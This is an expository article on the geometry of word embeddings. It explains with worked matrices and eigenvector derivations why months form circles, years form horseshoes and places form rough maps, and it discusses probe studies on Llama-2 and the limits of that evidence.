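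Storan and colleagues applied the averaging test to the months in text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, using the same window and weights as Karkada and colleagues. *R*² was 0.87, so distance alone accounts for most of the variation between entries. Sorting the 66 pairs of different months into six groups at random would give about 0.08 on average. The researchers report a shuffled baseline for this kind of score in their work on musical chords, which have a more complicated symmetry. The true arrangement of the chords scored 0.822, and none of 2,000 random relabellings scored as high.

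Some of the remaining 13 per cent may be sampling noise. Each month appears about 3,000 times in text8, so if words were placed at random, a given pair of months would fall within 16 words of each other only about 17 times. A count that small typically varies by about four. Karkada and colleagues' corpus is 160 times larger and should have much less of this noise.

The eigenvalues also show how far the months in text8 are from exact symmetry. In a circulant matrix the main eigenvalues come in equal pairs, as they did for the square of seasons, whose two patterns both had eigenvalue 2. For the months in text8 the first pair is 2.17 and 1.59, and the second is 0.88 and 0.76. The square roots of the first pair differ by about 17 per cent, so the circle that the months form should be longer in one direction than in the other by that amount.

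### "May", the world wars and number words

The symmetry fails for "may" because the vocabulary has one entry for both the month and the verb. The word appears 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as a typical month, and only about 16 per cent of those appearances seem to be the month. If the month co-occurs with April at three times the chance rate and the verb does so at the chance rate, the combined ratio is 0.16 × 3 + 0.84 × 1 = 1.32, and the M* entry falls from 1 to 0.28. The entry for May and June would fall in the same way, while the other ten pairs of neighbouring months would still have an entry of 1.

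A language model can use the rest of the sentence to tell the month "May" from the verb "may", but a table of counts combines them. To isolate the month, Storan and colleagues kept an occurrence of "may" only if the word before it was a digit, the next two words were digits, or a word beside it was another month. This left 3,129 occurrences, in line with the 2,771 to 3,650 for the other months. They then compared the word vectors predicted from the symmetry with those calculated directly from the counts. On a scale where 1 means that the two sets of vectors point in exactly the same directions, the filter raised the average agreement from 0.90 to 0.96, while shuffling the months' names gave 0.35. However, the filter selects some occurrences because another month is next to them, which raises May's co-occurrence with other months. Karkada and colleagues left the counts alone and excluded May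 when calculating the principal components of the word vectors.

The world wars break the symmetry in a different way. Karkada and colleagues found kinks in the curve of years at the First and Second World Wars, though the rest of the curve keeps its shape. They attribute the kinks to the many Wikipedia articles about wartime events. Frequent mentions alone would not produce a kink, because M* divides out frequency. The kinks more likely arise because articles about a war tend to mention several of its years together. The years 1914 and 1918 mark the start and end of one war, so they probably co-occur more often than 1924 and 1928, which are also four years apart.

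For number words, it is uncertain even which scale a translation symmetry would apply to. Rinaldi and Marelli trained word2vec on 2.8 billion words of English from web pages, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus, and compared the vectors for "two" to "twenty". They left out "one" because it is often a pronoun. They concluded that the similarity of two number words follows the ratio of the numbers, so that "two" and "four" differ in use about as much as "four" and "eight". If co-occurrence followed the same rule, adding the same amount to every number would not be a symmetry. Adding six, for example, turns "two" and "four" into "eight" and "ten", which have a different ratio. But equal ratios are equal distances on a logarithmic scale, so number words could have translation symmetry there.

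Word frequency could explain much of the evidence for the ratio rule. The distance between two words' vectors, together with a measure of how much the entries of each vector vary, predicted the ratio with an *R*² of 0.80. But the frequencies of the two words alone gave 0.77, because small numbers are much more common than large ones. The result also concerns similarity of use, whereas translation symmetry concerns co-occurrence. The number of times two number words appeared in the same sentence correlated only weakly (−0.26) with the difference between the numbers. Those counts were not divided by the chance rate, so they do not show whether number words have the symmetry on either scale.

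Storan and colleagues expect many families of words to have no such symmetry. A researcher who is free to choose the words' positions could also find a symmetry too easily, by choosing positions that fit the counts. The months and years are a fair test because the calendar fixes their positions in advance.

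## Why the months form a circle

Translation symmetry on a ring makes M* circulant, and the eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are waves. A wave here is a list of numbers, one per word, that rises and falls around the ring. Most waves come in pairs, a cosine and a sine of the same frequency, and each pair places the words on a circle.

### A ring of four seasons

Suppose the kernel is 1.0 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones (the numbers are again invented).

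| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| spring | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The word vectors come from the table's eigenvectors, which are the patterns that multiplying by the table only scales. The simplest is 1, 1, 1, 1. Its eigenvalue is 1.9 because every row of the table adds up to 1.9.

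The next pattern is 1, 0, −1, 0. The winter row gives 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, the spring row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the other two rows give −0.9 and 0, so the eigenvalue is 0.9. Shifting the pattern by one season, to 0, 1, 0, −1, gives the same eigenvalue. The last pattern is 1, −1, 1, −1. Its winter row gives 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the other rows give −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3, so the eigenvalue is 0.3.

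The constant pattern gives all four seasons the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector. To get coordinates from the other three patterns, we scale each one until its squared entries add up to its eigenvalue:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| spring | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| summer | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| autumn | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

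In coordinates 1 and 2, the seasons lie on a circle of radius 0.67, in calendar order. Coordinate 3 is +0.27 for winter and summer and −0.27 for spring and autumn.

We can check this figure against the kernel, since the squared distance between two words should be 2C(0) − 2C(*d*). That is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 for neighbours and 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 for opposites. In the coordinates, winter and spring differ by 0.67, 0.67 and 0.55, whose squares sum to 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 1.2. Winter and summer differ only in coordinate 1, by 1.34, which squares to 1.8.

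### Waves on a ring of any size

The patterns 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, −1 are the cosine and sine of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. With the months numbered from 0 (January) to 11 (December), a similar wave has the value cos(θ*m*) at month *m*, where θ is the angle it advances each month. The wave must repeat every twelve months, so twelve steps must make a whole number of turns, and θ must be a multiple of 30°.

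Now multiply M* by this wave and look at the row for month *m*. The month itself contributes C(0) cos(θ*m*). The two months at interval *d*, one earlier and one later, contribute

C(*d*) [cos(θ(*m* + *d*)) + cos(θ(*m* − *d*))] = 2C(*d*) cos(θ*d*) × cos(θ*m*).

The right-hand side is the month's own value times a factor that is the same for every month. At an interval of six there is only one month to count, so the factor there is C(6) cos(6θ). Adding up all the factors gives

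λ = C(0) + 2C(1) cos θ + 2C(2) cos 2θ + … + 2C(5) cos 5θ + C(6) cos 6θ.

Multiplying by M* therefore scales the whole wave by λ, so the wave is an eigenvector. The proof doesn't depend on the form of the kernel.

If we start with sin(θ*m*) instead, the two months at interval *d* contribute 2C(*d*) cos(θ*d*) × sin(θ*m*). The factor is the same, so the sine has the same eigenvalue as the cosine. We should expect this from the symmetry, because a sine is a cosine that starts later in the year and a circulant table has no special starting month.

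Because the eigenvalues are equal, the two scaled coordinates have the same amplitude, *r*. They are *r* cos(θ*m*) and *r* sin(θ*m*), with *r* = √(λ/6) because the squares of the twelve cosines add up to 6. By Pythagoras, every month is at distance *r* from the centre, so the months lie on a circle.

There are five of these circles. The once-a-year circle is the one in the usual picture of the months, and each month on it is 30° further round than the one before. On the twice-a-year circle the step is 60°, so January and July land on the same point. The remaining circles have steps of 90°, 120° and 150°. The five circles account for ten of the twelve eigenvectors, and the other two are the constant pattern and the alternating one.

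### The saddle in three dimensions

In three-dimensional plots, the months usually form a saddle, which researchers call a Pringle. The third coordinate comes from the wave that rises and falls twice a year, so the curve has two high points and two low points as it goes around the circle. The four seasons form the simplest version, with winter and summer high and spring and autumn low.

The figure can't lie flat because neighbouring corners are too far apart. In a flat square, the squared distance between opposite corners is exactly twice that between neighbours, but the kernel in the example requires 1.8 and 1.2, a ratio of only 1.5. The corners therefore have to sit alternately above and below a plane. The square would be flat if the kernel for neighbours were 0.55, halfway between 1.0 and 0.1, because the alternating pattern would then have eigenvalue 1.0 − 1.1 + 0.1 = 0. A kernel that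 falls steeply at first and then levels off, like the exponential curve that fits the months, is below the halfway value for neighbours, so it always buckles the square.

The buckling is substantial in real text. In Storan and colleagues' text8 counts, the twice-a-year eigenvalues are a little under half the size of the once-a-year ones, so the third coordinate reaches about two-thirds of the circle's radius. A three-dimensional plot shows the curve as a saddle but leaves out the second twice-a-year coordinate, which is nearly as large as the third, so the curve needs at least four dimensions.

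In a related example, Gurnee and colleagues took a highly curved circle in 150 dimensions and found its best approximation in five. The approximation keeps as much of the curvature as five dimensions allow, and in a three-dimensional view this curvature appears as ripples.

### The general result and the exponential kernel

Karkada and colleagues state the general result in Proposition 1, which covers words evenly spaced on a ring or on a grid that wraps round in several directions. If the words have translation symmetry and their vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce M* in full, each principal component is a cosine or sine of the word's position, and its squared size is proportional to the Fourier transform of the kernel at that frequency. The Fourier transform measures how much of each wave a function contains, and for the months it is the formula for λ above. The proof makes the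 same substitution with complex numbers, so that one calculation covers both cosine and sine.

The full statement also allows for negative eigenvalues. It assumes that the positive and negative parts of M* both have the symmetry, and it uses the absolute value of λ. The proposition does not determine where January lies on the circle, because rotating the circle leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. It also does not determine which wave is strongest, because that depends on the kernel.

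Their Corollary 2 applies the result to the exponential kernel that wraps round the year. It measures position on a scale from −1 to 1, so a year has length 2 and a wave that makes *n* turns per year has *k* = π*n*. The distance over which the exponential falls to 37 per cent of its value is σ. On a ring with very many words, the amplitude of each wave is proportional to

√(1/(1 + σ²*k*²)).

Only the ratios between amplitudes are worth comparing, because the predictions usually miss the absolute size.

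For a ring with a limited number of words, the corollary has an exact formula, in which λ is proportional to 1/(1 − 2*q* cos θ + *q*²). Here *q* is the factor by which the exponential falls from one word to the next. If it falls to 37 per cent over three months, then σ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.72, and the circles have these sizes relative to the once-a-year circle:

| Turns per year | Very many words | Twelve words |
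|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The measured ratio for the twice-a-year circle in text8 is about 0.66, if we average the two eigenvalues in each pair. The formula gives the same ratio if the exponential falls to 37 per cent in just under two months. This is weak evidence for the formula, because we can adjust σ to match a single ratio. A proper test would check whether one value of σ fits many waves.

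### Why the slowest wave comes first

A plot of the first two principal components shows the calendar circle only if the once-a-year wave has the largest eigenvalue. The formula for λ explains why it does. For pairs of different months, C(1) and C(2) are the largest values of the kernel. The once-a-year wave multiplies them by cos 30° = 0.87 and cos 60° = 0.5, so both add to λ. The five-times-a-year wave multiplies C(1) by −0.87, so the strongest co-occurrences reduce its eigenvalue. With the exponential kernel, the quantity 1 − 2*q* cos θ + *q*² increases with frequency, so slower waves always have larger eigenvalues.

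Symmetry guarantees the circles, but the calendar circle comes first only because nearby months co-occur most. A different kernel can reverse the order. Suppose opposite seasons co-occurred more than neighbouring ones, with kernel values of 1.0 for a season with itself, 0.1 for neighbours and 0.4 for opposites. The table would still be circulant and have the same eigenvectors, but the circle's eigenvalue would be 0.6 and the alternating pattern's would be 1.2. The first principal component would put winter and summer on one side and spring and autumn on the other. The circle would be in the second and third components, so a plot of only the first two would not show it.

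The strongest wave in real data can be a fast one. Storan and colleagues found that for the chords in Bach's chorales, the strongest wave completes five cycles around the scale.

Numbers may be another example. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 rise and fall in waves of each frequency as the numbers increase. Waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers were stronger than waves of similar frequency. This was true of large language models and of two word-embedding models, GloVe and FastText. Co-occurrence could produce such waves if numbers with the same last digit appeared together unusually often.

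However, the frequencies of numbers in text also rise and fall with the same periods. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in web text with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, then trained a transformer on the result. This removed any pattern in which numbers appear together, but the waves remained in the number vectors. So these waves can arise without a kernel that favours them, and their cause may not lie in M*, which divides out frequency.

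### Months and dates in word vectors

In the word vectors that Karkada and colleagues calculated from Wikipedia, the months form the predicted circle in calendar order. They estimated σ from the months' co-occurrence counts, used Corollary 2 to draw the predicted curve and Gram matrix, and compared both visually with the measured ones by plotting them side by side. Thousands of other words could have distorted the circle, because the vectors come from the whole 25,000-word matrix.

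Storan and colleagues calculated vectors from the twelve-by-twelve table for text8, after filtering out the verb "may", and compared the first four components with the predicted circles. The once-a-year wave accounted for 99 and 86 per cent of the first two components, and the twice-a-year wave for 92 and 88 per cent of the next two. A random pattern would average 17 per cent. The median step between months was 31° on the once-a-year circle and 66° on the twice-a-year circle, where the theory predicts 30° and 60°.

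The reported agreement of 0.96, against 0.35 for shuffled names, is the mean cosine of the angle between each month's predicted and measured vectors. The median was 0.97, and 95 per cent of the 500 shuffles scored below about 0.53. Shuffled names score above zero partly because the researchers rotated each predicted circle to its best fit before scoring it.

The predictions are not fully independent of the vectors, because both come from the same small table. The researchers averaged the table's entries to get the kernel, then compared the eigenvectors of the averaged table with those of the original. The high score shows that the months' departures from exact symmetry are too small to distort the circle much. The comparison does not test whether vectors from a full vocabulary would have the same shape.

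Prieto and colleagues found the circle with a different kind of model, an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Theirs compressed the list of words found in each block of Wikipedia text to 1,000 numbers. The weights it learned for the months formed a circle in their first two principal components, and so did the raw data recording which months appeared in each block.

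The autoencoder's circle depends on compression. A smaller experiment used twelve artificial features whose correlations wrapped around like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. The simplified word2vec keeps its circle even with extra dimensions. It is trained to reproduce the co-occurrence table itself, and extra dimensions let its vectors do so more closely.

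Twelve months are too few to test the faster waves well. On the four-times-a-year circle, they occupy only three points. Karkada and colleagues therefore went through Wikipedia again and treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. This gives a ring of 365 words with 182 circles, and the corollary predicts the relative sizes of all the circles from one value of σ. Using dates should also remove most of the trouble with "May", since "May 1" is rarely a verb followed by a number.

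To display the faster waves, they plotted pairs of components against each other. The theory predicts Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it swings at one rate from side to side and at another rate up and down:

*x* = A sin(*at*), *y* = B sin(*bt* + δ).

Here *t* is the time of year, *a* and *b* are the frequencies of the two waves, A and B are their amplitudes, and δ is the difference between their starting points. Two once-a-year waves a quarter of a cycle apart give a circle. Plotting a once-a-year wave against a twice-a-year wave gives a figure of eight, or an arch that the dates follow out and back, depending on δ. The vectors for the 365 dates trace such curves, and the researchers report that Corollary 2 predicts their amplitudes, frequencies and starting points. They support this with plots but give no numerical measure of the fit.

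## Why years form a curve and places form a map

The years from 1700 to 2020 lie on a line with two ends, so their table is Toeplitz but not circulant. The proof for the ring of months does not apply to them, because the last year does not wrap around to the first. The vectors of the years still rise and fall in waves, but the ends of the line determine which waves are possible.

### Why a line of years bends

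We scale the years so that 1700 is at −1, 1860 at 0 and 2020 at 1, which makes one year 1/160 of a unit. We assume the kernel is e^(−*d*/σ) and set σ = 1 to keep the arithmetic easy, so the kernel falls to 37 per cent of its maximum over 160 years. As before, the squared distance between two vectors is 2C(0) − 2C(*d*), which is 0.0125 for a gap of one year and 0.0248 for a gap of two.

On a straight line, doubling a distance multiplies its square by four. Here the square only doubles, which by Pythagoras' theorem means that the second step is at right angles to the first. The vectors of any three consecutive years, such as 1800, 1801 and 1802, therefore form almost exactly a right angle. A path that keeps turning in new directions needs a great many dimensions. Over long intervals, it also gets hardly any further from its starting point. The interval from 1700 to 2020 is twice as long as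 that from 1700 to 1860, but the distance between the vectors is only 17 per cent greater.

No plot can show such a path in full. Plots of the years keep only the few components along which the years vary most, and in those components the path looks like a smooth curve.

### Sines and cosines on a line with ends

Proposition 3 of Karkada and colleagues gives those components for an exponential kernel and very many evenly spaced words. They are alternately sines and cosines of position, sin(*kx*) and cos(*kx*), with each cosine shifted to average zero. The wavenumber *k* sets how fast a wave oscillates, and the strength of each component is

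λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²*k*²).

The proof relies on a special property of the exponential. When the years are very close together, multiplying a pattern *f* by the table becomes an integral:

(H*f*)(*x*) = ∫ e^(−|*x* − *y*|/σ) *f*(*y*) d*y*, from −1 to 1.

If we differentiate e^(−|*x*|/σ) twice, we get the same function divided by σ², except at *x* = 0, where the curve has a sharp point. So if we take H*f* and subtract σ² times its second derivative, everything cancels except the contribution from the sharp point, which is 2σ*f*(*x*). This operation undoes H, apart from the factor 2σ.

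Now suppose that φ is an eigenvector, so Hφ = λφ. Undoing H on both sides gives λ(φ − σ²φ″) = 2σφ, which we can rearrange as

φ″ = −*k*²φ, with *k*² = (2σ/λ − 1)/σ².

Sines and cosines are the functions whose second derivative is a negative multiple of themselves. Solving the second equation for λ gives the formula for the strength.

So far any *k* would do. The ends rule out most values. At the right-hand end, every other year is to the left, so a small step further right would shrink all contributions to the integral in the same proportion. The slope of Hφ at *x* = 1 must therefore be −1/σ times its height. For a sine this means *k* cos *k* = −(1/σ) sin *k*, or

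tan *k* = −σ*k*,

which only certain values of *k* satisfy. For the cosines, subtracting the average vector changes the condition to tan *k* = *k*/(1 + σ(1 + σ)*k*²). The sines already average zero, so the subtraction leaves them alone.

With σ = 1, the first three components are:

| Component | Wave | *k* | Turns from end to end | Strength | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sine | 2.03 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 45% |
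| 2 | cosine | 3.29 | 1.05 | 0.17 | 20% |
| 3 | sine | 4.91 | 1.56 | 0.08 | 9% |

On the ring, every wave makes a whole number of turns and most waves come in pairs of equal strength, so the circle of months can be rotated freely. On the line, the waves make fractional numbers of turns and all have different strengths, so only the sign of each component is arbitrary. The result for the line is also narrower, because this proof works only for the exponential kernel, whereas the ring gives waves for any kernel.

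### The horseshoe and its ripples

Scaling each wave by its strength gives coordinates for the years:

| Year | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | −0.51 | −0.38 | 0.27 |
| 1780 | −0.49 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| 1860 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1940 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| 2020 | 0.51 | −0.38 | −0.27 |

The first two coordinates trace an arch, with 1860 at the top and the oldest and newest years at the ends. Statisticians call this a horseshoe. The ends curl slightly inwards because the first coordinate, a sine, peaks at 0.57 in about 1984 and falls to 0.51 by 2020. They curl more when the kernel fades faster. If the kernel fell to 37 per cent over 32 years (σ = 0.2), the first coordinate would drop to less than half its peak at the ends of the arch.

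The third coordinate changes direction twice along the arch, so in three dimensions the curve twists. Each further component adds a faster, smaller wave. These waves are the ripples researchers have seen on such curves inside language models.

In the vectors calculated from Wikipedia, the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve of this kind. Karkada and colleagues plotted pairs of components against each other and found the predicted Lissajous curves, apart from the kinks at the two world wars. As with the months, they compared the curves by eye. They also report that the choice of first and last year makes little difference to the shape, so the top of the arch marks the middle of whatever period the researcher picked. For the years 1800 to 1900, it would be near 1850 regardless of what happened that year.

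### From a line to a map

Places vary in two directions, so the two slowest waves over a square region run west to east and south to north. Near the centre, both waves are almost straight lines. Using them as the axes of a plot gives a map that is recognisable in the centre and distorted at the edges.

Karkada and colleagues calculated this shape for square grids with an exponential kernel. In a 31 by 31 grid, the centre keeps its layout while the edges bend, and slices through the sheet are horseshoe-shaped, like the curve for the years. Other researchers had found similar distorted grids when a language model read a random walk over a grid of words.

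Real places are not evenly spaced, and no formula gives their components. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers therefore built an artificial table from geography alone. Its entry for two states is 10e^(−*d*/20), where *d* is the distance between their centres in degrees, so the entry falls to 37 per cent over roughly 2,200 kilometres. They then found the table's eigenvectors by computer and coloured a map of the states with each one. (An M* entry can never exceed 2, but the factor of 10 affects only the size of the figure.)

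The strongest patterns change slowly across the country, and the word vectors of the state names show similar patterns. The fit is loose, and the researchers give no score for it. They chose both numbers in the kernel by eye, although they say the patterns hardly depend on them. The Gram matrices of the state names also contain signals unrelated to distance. Even so, the artificial table contains no text, so its resemblance to the word vectors is evidence that distance shapes how the state names co-occur.

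A plot of the first two components doesn't always look like a map. The contiguous United States is about twice as wide as it is tall, so the second wave from coast to coast is about as long as the first wave from south to north. If the second coast-to-coast wave is stronger, the plot shows a horseshoe with the coasts at its ends, and latitude appears only in the third component. A linear probe avoids this problem because it can combine any of the components.

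### Probes for coordinates and dates

The best-known probes of this kind are those of Gurnee and Tegmark. They fed six lists of names, with almost 187,000 entries in all, through the Llama-2 models and recorded the vector at the last token of each name. They fitted a linear probe at every layer and tested it on unseen names. These are the *R*² scores from a layer 60 per cent of the way through the smallest and largest models:

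| Names | Target | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural networks scored barely better than linear probes, and asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

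Part of such a score comes from spelling. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates from short runs of letters in the names, without any language model, and reached 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.33 for New York City. Probes on world and US places score well above these baselines, but probes on New York do not, so borough names and street numbers in the text could account for their scores.

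Barenholtz repeated the original analysis for world places and historical figures. Llama-2 7B scored 0.87 for places and 0.78 for figures, almost exactly the published values. Most of its lead over averaged word vectors comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing that each place sits at the average position for its country would score 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes have a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones.

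Barenholtz also tried static vectors that a simpler program had learned, one for each Wikipedia article, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have separate vectors. These scored 0.79 on coordinates, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for Llama-2 on the same places, and 0.80 on year of death, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2. Location predictions from Llama-2 are still much more accurate, with a median error of 758 kilometres against 2,448 for the article vectors.

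Texts can be put in chronological order without a probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial models that turn a whole text into one vector. They subtracted the vectors of some early texts from those of some late ones and ranked the remaining texts along the resulting direction. They report that this recovers much of the order of US presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019. A single direction could do this if the texts lie along a gently curved line, as the theory predicts for years.

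### How a probe rebuilds a straight line from waves

If the vectors contain only waves, it is odd that a weighted sum of their entries can give a date, which increases steadily. The solution is that waves can add up to a straight line. For positions from −1 to 1,

*x* = (2/π) [sin π*x* − ½ sin 2π*x* + ⅓ sin 3π*x* − …].

The sines in this sum also appear in the vectors of words on a ring, so a probe only has to learn their weights. The first sine accounts for 6/π², or 61 per cent, of the variance of *x*. The second accounts for a quarter as much and the third for a ninth as much. The cosines contribute nothing, because they have the same value at *x* and −*x*.

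In Proposition 4, Karkada and colleagues use this to bound the error of a probe limited to the *r* strongest components, provided that slower waves are stronger. The bound falls as 1/*r* for a ring, but only as 1/√*r* for a surface that wraps around in two directions, where halving it takes four times as many components.

A steadily increasing number is hard to represent on a ring because it has to jump back to its starting value where the ring closes, and smooth waves approximate jumps poorly. The line in Proposition 3 has no such jump. With σ = 1, its first component alone explains all but about 5 per cent of the variance. The second component, a cosine, does not help explain the rest.

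| Components used | Variance left on a ring | Variance left on a line, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | 24% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 11% | less than 0.1% |

This may also explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could predict roughly the right order from only the strongest principal components but needed many more to predict the right values. The first wave on a line puts nearly all the years in order, but it compresses the intervals near the ends, and the probe needs faster waves to stretch them out again.

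Karkada and colleagues tested the proposition on the word vectors for 1900 to 2020. They kept the *r* strongest components, fitted a probe to 60 years chosen at random and tested it on 60 others, repeating this 100 times for each *r*. The error on the training years fell as they added components. At *r* = 60, the probe had as many weights as training years, so it could fit every training year exactly, but its error on the other years rose sharply. A penalty on large weights removed this peak.

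They report that the training error falls at the rate in Proposition 4. However, the proposition covers scales that wrap round, and the years do not. On a line with σ = 1, the error should fall much faster than 1/*r*. A slower fall could mean that the real kernel fades over a short span compared with the 120 years. With σ = 0.2, for example, the first component leaves 17 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the next few behave more as they would on a ring. Noise in the vectors could also slow the fall. The result is consistent with Proposition 4, which gives only an upper limit, but it is not a sharp test of the formula for lines.

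A probe can rebuild a line from waves only over the range it was fitted on. With the years from 1700 to 2020 and σ = 1 again, a probe fitted on the first component using only 1780 to 1940 dates those years almost perfectly, because the sine is nearly straight there. But the sine flattens and turns back after 1940, so the same probe dates 2020 to about 1938.

Real probes also predict poorly for places left out of training. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, their probes placed it in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, predictions for the missing continent were worse than guessing its average position, both for the language models and for the static vectors. Bending waves could cause these errors, but Gurnee and Tegmark point out a simpler possible explanation. If a model only had a separate direction for each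 country, a probe could learn the coordinates of every country in its training examples but would have no information about a country left out of them.

### Waves appear in almost any smooth data

All this may make the theory look better supported than it is, because principal components also form waves in many data sets unrelated to language.

The formula for the years is an old result. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) studied how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 669 occasions in 2005. It measured the distance between two members by how often their votes differed, and used an exponential to give large distances less weight. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. To explain the horseshoes, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes imagined politicians evenly spaced from left to right and solved the resulting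 equation. Their solution is Proposition 3 with σ = 2, in a different notation. They write that applied statistics has hundreds of examples of horseshoes, including some from archaeology and from data on the plants around a lake.

Biologists have found the same effect in maps of genetic variation. In many species, genetic similarity fades with distance. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) explains that this creates periodic patterns in maps of principal components, which can be mistaken for traces of particular migrations, and presents a method for removing the effect. In physics, *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives wave-like components for any system on a regular grid whose statistics are the same everywhere. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t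 always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), which discusses a paper by Shinn on such effects in neuroscience, warns that the simple patterns principal component analysis finds can mislead.

Even a random walk, with no information about history or language, produces a horseshoe. Suppose we give the year 1700 a random vector and then get each later year's vector by adding a small random step to the one before. On average, the squared distance between two years is proportional to the time between them, as it is with the exponential kernel for short intervals. The principal components of this random walk are sines and cosines, and the first two form an arch with the years in order.

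An arch of years or a Lissajous curve is, by itself, very weak evidence about what produced it, because vectors form waves whenever similarity fades smoothly with distance. This general result is compatible with the explanation by word counts. Karkada and colleagues propose that the similarity of two years fades because they co-occur less often as the interval between them grows. A confirmed prediction that does not follow from smoothness alone could support this explanation.

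The relative sizes of the waves are one such prediction, because they depend on σ:

| Source of the vectors | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Exponential kernel, σ = 1 | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Exponential kernel, σ = 0.2 | 19% | 15% | 11% |

Karkada and colleagues get σ from the co-occurrence counts, and σ alone then determines the predicted size and wavenumber of every component. These predictions could easily have been wrong. The researchers report that both the sizes and the wavenumbers match for the years, but they show this only in plots and do not compare the fit with that of a random walk. A numerical comparison over the first ten or twenty components would be more convincing.

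The counts also let us predict when a curve should close. December and January co-occur about as often as other neighbouring months, so the months' vectors should form a loop, and they do. If the vectors merely changed smoothly from January to December, they would instead form a horseshoe with those two months at its ends.

Smoothness also always puts the slowest wave first, whereas a kernel need not, as the chords of Bach's chorales showed.

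The kinks at the world wars are also suggestive, because the curve of years is distorted at the dates where the counts probably depart from the symmetry. But the researchers explained the kinks after seeing them, so a stronger test is to change the counts deliberately and see what happens to the shape.

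## Why the shape survives when the direct counts are removed

An obvious objection is that the derivation is nearly a tautology. With enough dimensions and no negative eigenvalues, the inner products of the months' vectors equal the months' entries in M*, so a table with the symmetry of a circle has to produce a circle. The sines and cosines describe the shape neatly but add nothing to what is already in the table.

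Similarly, Storan and colleagues write that the structure of their chord vectors is "theoretically guaranteed" once the counts have the symmetry, and Karkada and colleagues note that their formulas follow from the equality between the Gram matrix and the table.

But real models don't have enough dimensions for that equality to hold. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and represents each with only 2,304 numbers. Vectors that short lose most of the table, and the proofs don't guarantee that the months' entries survive. A circle in short vectors therefore needs a further explanation.

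### Deleting the counts between months

Karkada and colleagues looked for that explanation by editing the Wikipedia table. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance rate, which turns all 144 entries in the months' block of M* into zeros. They left the other roughly 625 million entries unchanged. Then they calculated 1,000-dimensional vectors for the 25,000 words, again leaving May out when finding the principal components.

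The months still formed a circle in calendar order. The inner products of their vectors also closely matched the original month-to-month entries, which had been removed from the table. If the researchers had used only the twelve-by-twelve block, as Storan and colleagues did, all twelve vectors would have been zero and there would have been no circle. The circle must have come from the months' co-occurrence with the other 24,988 words.

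The experiment removed the counts of months with each other but kept their counts with other words, such as "snow". The paper's abstract describes this edit as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. That would be a harsher test, because deleting a sentence that mentions January, February and snow would also lower the counts of "snow" with each month.

### How other words restore the circle

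Many words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". A small invented table shows how such words can restore the circle of months after the direct counts are removed.

Suppose the name of each of the four seasons has an M* entry of 1 with itself, 0 with the neighbouring seasons and −1 with the opposite season. We add the same number of related words for each season and give them entries by the same rule. For example, "ski" has an entry of 1 with "winter" and every other winter word, 0 with "spring", and −1 with "summer" and "beach". We then set the sixteen entries between the season names to zero and keep only the two strongest eigenmodes.

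| Seasonal words per season | Top eigenvalue before the edit | Top eigenvalue after | Restored product of "winter" with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.24 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 22 | 21.83 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 202 | 201.98 | 0.98 |

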